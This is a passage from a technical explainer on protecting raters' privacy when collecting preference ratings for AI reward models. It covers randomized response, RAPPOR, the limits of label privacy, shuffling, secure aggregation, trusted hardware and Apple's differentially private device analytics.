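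A standard error of 14 points is still too large for most comparisons of two outputs. But a collector who only wants the average preference rate over all 200 pairs can pool the 10,000 messages, which brings the standard error back to about one point. The collector can also use the coin only for sensitive pairs. If only 4 of the 200 are political, and each rater sends one of those 4, each political pair gets about 2,500 messages and has a standard error of two points. Raters can then send the other 196 ratings openly, as long as those ratings don't also give clues to their politics.

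### When the same question comes back

Repeating one question has the same effect as asking many related ones. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe a person who answers a yes/no question 100 times, flipping a fresh coin each time with p = 0.75. If 75 of the answers are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1 in 7 × 10^23.

Google built RAPPOR into its Chrome browser to collect statistics from users who had opted in. RAPPOR solves the problem by tossing the main coin only once. The browser stores the noisy result and uses it in place of the true answer whenever the question is repeated. Even after an unlimited number of reports, the collector can learn only the stored answer, so ε never exceeds the level of that first toss. RAPPOR then randomizes the stored answer again with a new toss of a second coin for each report. It does this because its reports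 are strings of bits, and an unchanging string could be used to track the browser, though a single stored A or B would be too short to do so.

For ratings, this works when the same pair appears again, but not when 20 different pairs share a political leaning, because each pair has its own coin toss. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that correlated answers weaken the guarantee in this way. Using one toss for all 20 pairs wouldn't fix this, because it would reverse either every answer or none. The collector would see which pairs the rater had judged alike, and one known answer would reveal the other 19.

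RAPPOR also stores a separate noisy result for each true value, which can weaken privacy if raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater sees one pair ten times, enters B nine times and A once by accident. If the two stored results differ, the collector sees nine copies of one answer and one of the other. It can infer that the rare one was a slip, and its odds on which answer the rater prefers then change by a factor of 9 instead of 3. Rating software should therefore store one message per pair and resend it whatever the rater enters later, but the collector can then no longer use repeated pairs to measure the rater's error rate.

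The protection from storing a rater's randomized answer also depends on the operator not asking the same person again under another account or on another device, where the answer would be randomized again. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can learn more this way than the stated ε allows. They suggest linking the stored answer to the account, which helps only people who use one account.

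### Text that accompanies a rating

The coin provides *label privacy*, which means that it protects only the rating, and a comment can reveal even that. If the software sends "A" with the comment "B explains my party's position fairly", the collector knows that the coin flipped the answer.

The simplest remedy is to drop the comment box. A collector who needs reasons can offer a short menu of them and randomize the answer and the reason together. With two answers and three reasons, the software would send the true combination, out of six, 37.5% of the time at ε = ln 3. If the six combinations are equally common, the collector would need about 16 raters to match one truthful direct answer, compared with 4 for an evenly split A/B choice.

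The prompt can also reveal sensitive information, even when the rating is randomized. If a user asks for advice about the antidepressants they take and gives the answer a thumbs down, randomization hides the rating, but the collector can still read that the user takes antidepressants. This happens because ordinary users rate conversations they started. If the collector instead writes the prompts and assigns them to contractors at random, a question about abortion reveals nothing about the contractor who sees it.

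Google has developed ways to learn from such conversations without letting its staff read them. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model analyses the text inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. According to slides that USENIX, a computing association, published in 2026, the model turns each transcript into a label such as "business meeting". The system counts the labels, limits each user's influence on the counts and adds noise, with an ε of 1 per user for discovering labels. It withholds labels that are too rare.

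*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) groups conversations and extracts keywords under differential privacy, and a language model then writes a summary.

A developer could use methods like these to learn that many of the conversations with a thumbs down concerned medication, but not to collect ordinary training data for a reward model, because that data must include the prompt and both answers. The developer would have to train the model inside the sealed hardware or use prompts that no user wrote.

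### What the collector can already guess

ε limits how much a message changes the collector's belief, not the belief itself. Suppose a collector is already 90% sure that a rater prefers B, perhaps because the rater's public profile names a political party. A "B" raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or 96%. An "A" lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%. The collector's best guess is B in both cases. Lowering ε would only keep the collector closer to 90%.

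Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, proved that no ε above zero can guarantee a limit on how accurately someone infers the private labels. Part of the proof is that if the rest of the data determines the label, an attacker who knows the pattern can infer every label correctly without using the randomized ones. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can learn it by training a model on the randomized labels, because the flips average out. Running that model on its training examples then recovers most of the original labels.

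The researchers demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. One method with ε = 0.1 produced a model that correctly classified 97.0% of new images and 96.2% of the images whose labels the method was supposed to protect. The similar figures suggest that the model could label any image because it had learned what the digits look like, not because it had memorized individual labels.

They therefore propose to measure an attacker's *advantage*, the gain in accuracy over the best possible prediction that doesn't use the private labels. Label privacy limits this gain to

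1 − 2/(1 + e^ε)

which equals 2p − 1 for Warner's coin. The limit is 50 percentage points at ε = ln 3 and 5 points at ε = 0.1. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the running example, a collector who guesses that every rater prefers A is right 70% of the time, and one who also uses the messages is right 75% of the time. In a test on advertising data, where people rarely click, an attack guessed nearly 97% of the labels correctly. At moderate values of ε it still did worse than a prediction made without them.

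Wu and colleagues conclude that accurate guesses are not in themselves a failure of label privacy, since the attacker could have made them anyway. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it may not reassure a rater who fears being linked to B, because that rater cares what the collector believes, however the collector came to believe it. Only measures other than randomizing the answers can address this, such as collecting fewer personal details or letting raters work under pseudonyms.

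### What a group's rate gives away

The collector may also become 90% certain of one rater's preference from other people's ratings. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 raters work in the same office, where 90% prefer B. About 140 of them report B, and the collector uses those reports to estimate a rate of 90%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. It then becomes about 90% sure that any given member of the office prefers B, up from 30%. That multiplies the odds by 21, compared with the factor of 3 in the guarantee.

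The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the effect of a person's own message. If one member had given the other answer or not taken part, the estimate for the office would have been almost the same. The rest of the evidence came from the 199 colleagues, and changing the odds of one person's coin can't prevent that.

Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova present breakdowns by location as a benefit of RAPPOR, since each person's privacy guarantee remains intact. These breakdowns can still threaten raters, because a company that learns that one office strongly prefers a competitor's answers could act against the whole office without knowing who sent which response.

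Noise gives small groups some protection, but less as each member gives more ratings. Suppose a team of 20 people all have the same 90% preference. If each person gives one rating, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. If each rates 50 political pairs, flipping a new coin each time, the coin adds about 2.7 points of uncertainty to the team's average.

A collector can promise not to calculate rates for groups below a certain size, but distrustful raters have no way to check. Removing the office or team from each message before the collector receives it would be safer, but this conflicts with weighting by region, one of the remedies for withheld answers. A reasonable compromise is for each message to identify only which of a few large regions the rater is in.

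### Who runs the coin

Most collectors would supply the software that randomizes the ratings. Without the rater noticing, that software could save the true answer before randomizing it, or generate its random numbers from a starting value that the collector knows and can use to undo the randomization. Even if the software does neither, monitoring can capture the true answer in a screenshot taken when the rater clicks.

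Explanations of differential privacy often fail to tell people whom they need to trust. In *I Need a Better Description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2023) surveyed 2,424 people about sharing salary or medical data. Respondents were more willing to share if they knew that certain leaks couldn't happen. But descriptions modelled on those used by companies, agencies and the press raised expectations haphazardly and did not make respondents more willing to share. Labels that list who could see the true rating would be more useful for feedback data too.

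A rater who tosses a physical coin needs to trust only that nobody is watching it, because a screenshot would show only the randomized answer. This is the strongest protection against a hostile collector, though tossing coins by hand has practical drawbacks.

**Open and attested code.** Publishing the source code lets outsiders check the randomization, but raters also need to know that their device runs the published program. With *attestation*, a chip signs a statement identifying the running program, and anyone can compare that program with the published version. Cheu and colleagues recommend attestation to stop participants from manipulating their messages, so the same check could reassure both the raters and the collector. Raters then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who reviewed the code. Contractors on a monitored laptop gain little, because other software can record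 their choice before the attested program receives it.

In cryptographic randomized response, the rater and the collector toss the coin together. In a version with envelopes, the rater seals their true answer in three envelopes and the opposite answer in a fourth, shuffles them, and lets the collector open one. The collector sees the true answer with probability 0.75 but can't tell whether the answer is true. The rater can't control which envelope the collector opens. In the digital version, encryption replaces the envelopes, and a mathematical proof shows that three answers match and one differs without revealing which is which. The protocol can also hide the collector's choice from the rater, so the rater can't quit in response to an unwelcome result. The rater still has to trust the program that does the encryption.

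A *shuffler* is an intermediary that collects the randomized messages, removes the senders' identities and passes the messages to the collector in random order. The collector then sees only how many As and Bs arrived. With 10,000 raters and p = 0.75, even a collector who already knew the true answers of all but one would almost never change its odds about the remaining rater's answer by more than 5% after seeing these counts.

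Shuffling therefore allows much less randomization of each answer. At ε = 3, the collector's odds on a rater's answer would almost never change by more than 20%, and the standard error falls to 0.5 points, close to that of a direct poll. In *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited*, Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2020) applied shuffling to smartphone locations in New York and achieved an overall ε of 0.5, although the local ε was about 12, which gives a message little protection on its own. They acknowledge that this requires great trust in the anonymization. If the shuffler and the collector cooperate, only the local ε remains.

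The paper also recommends splitting a person's data into messages that nobody can link, which addresses the problem of repeated ratings. If 10,000 people judge each pair, a contractor's 20 consistent political ratings would typically change the odds by about 5%, compared with 59,000-fold if the collector could link them.

Gadotti and colleagues point out that if users trust the shuffler to remove all identifiers, the noise is mostly unnecessary. This is true as long as the shuffler is honest and the group is large and gives varied answers. The noise still gives users some protection if the shuffler fails, and it also helps when everyone in a small group gives the same answer.

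**Secure aggregation** lets the collector decrypt only a total. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its answer and the other subtracts. Each masked answer looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The system can then add noise once to the total instead of to every answer. With 10,000 raters and ε = ln 3, the standard deviation of that noise is about 1.3 raters, compared with about 87 for randomized response.

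Raters have to trust that the system adds the noise and that most participants are real. A collector that controlled all the other accounts could subtract their answers, leaving only the noise to protect the last rater. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines cryptographic aggregation with attested hardware so that users need to place less trust in any single party. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) relies on trusted hardware for the server's processing. In such a system, a flaw in the chip could expose the original data.

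The table compares these options for 10,000 raters, of whom 30% prefer B, assuming that nobody lies or ignores the coin. ε is ln 3 for every option except shuffling, where the coin has ε = 3.

| Who or what randomizes | What the rater has to trust | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Physical coin | That nobody watches the toss | 1.0 point |
| Collector's own software | The collector | 1.0 point |
| Attested software on the rater's device | The chip's maker, the code's reviewers and the rest of the device | 1.0 point |
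| Cryptographic randomized response | The protocol and the program that runs it | 1.0 point |
| Weak coin with shuffling | That the shuffler does not cooperate with the collector | 0.5 points |
| Secure aggregation with noise on the total | The protocol, the source of the noise and the presence of other real raters | 0.5 points |

Shuffling and aggregation suit polls in which many people rate the same pair, but training data for reward models often contain only one rating per pair. A shuffled message still has to identify the pair, so a collector that knows who was shown that pair also knows who sent the message. Aggregation doesn't hide the rating either, because the total for a pair with one rating is that rating. Devices could instead calculate updates to the reward model and let the collector see only their sum, but this takes much more engineering than adding a coin flip to a rating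 page.

Both methods also make contractors harder to manage. The collector can pay them for taking part, but the protection that frightened raters need also prevents it from tracing careless answers to a person.

### Apple's device signals

Apple already uses a method related to randomized response to improve AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple learns what people ask of Genmoji, a feature that draws a new emoji from a written description. Apple randomly polls the devices of users who have opted in to share analytics, asking whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on the device. Each device sends either the true answer or a randomly selected one. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. Apple says the responses carry no IP address or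 any ID that it could link to an Apple account.

Apple uses another approach for longer texts such as emails, because it doesn't want to collect them. It generates synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical representations of them to participating devices. Each device compares these with a small sample of the user's recent emails, which never leave the device, and sends back a noisy signal about which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which synthetic messages are most popular and uses them to test or train its models.

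A rating system could use this idea to avoid exposing prompts. A user's device could match a private conversation to the nearest synthetic one and send a noisy rating of the synthetic conversation. The device would also need to randomize the match, since the match reveals the topic.

Apple's signals measure what people do rather than which output they prefer. The device supplies the answer, so users can't lie or ignore the coin flip, but they must trust Apple's software. Apple's description gives no value for ε, so outsiders can't calculate how much one signal reveals.

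In the same 2025 post, Apple stated as a principle that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. That has since changed for users who agree. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reports that the iPhone software released on 14 September 2026 asks users to let Apple collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, collects reports that Apple was already using the same types of data from users who opted in to improve Siri, and that "review personnel" may look at what Apple collects.

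Apple still collects the noisy signals, and in August 2026 its privacy page still described collecting aggregate trends through device analytics. But these signals can only show that a request is common, and can't provide real conversations for training. If Apple changes its policy, it still can't remove the noise from signals it has already received, whereas the privacy of recordings and transcripts depends on how Apple continues to handle them.
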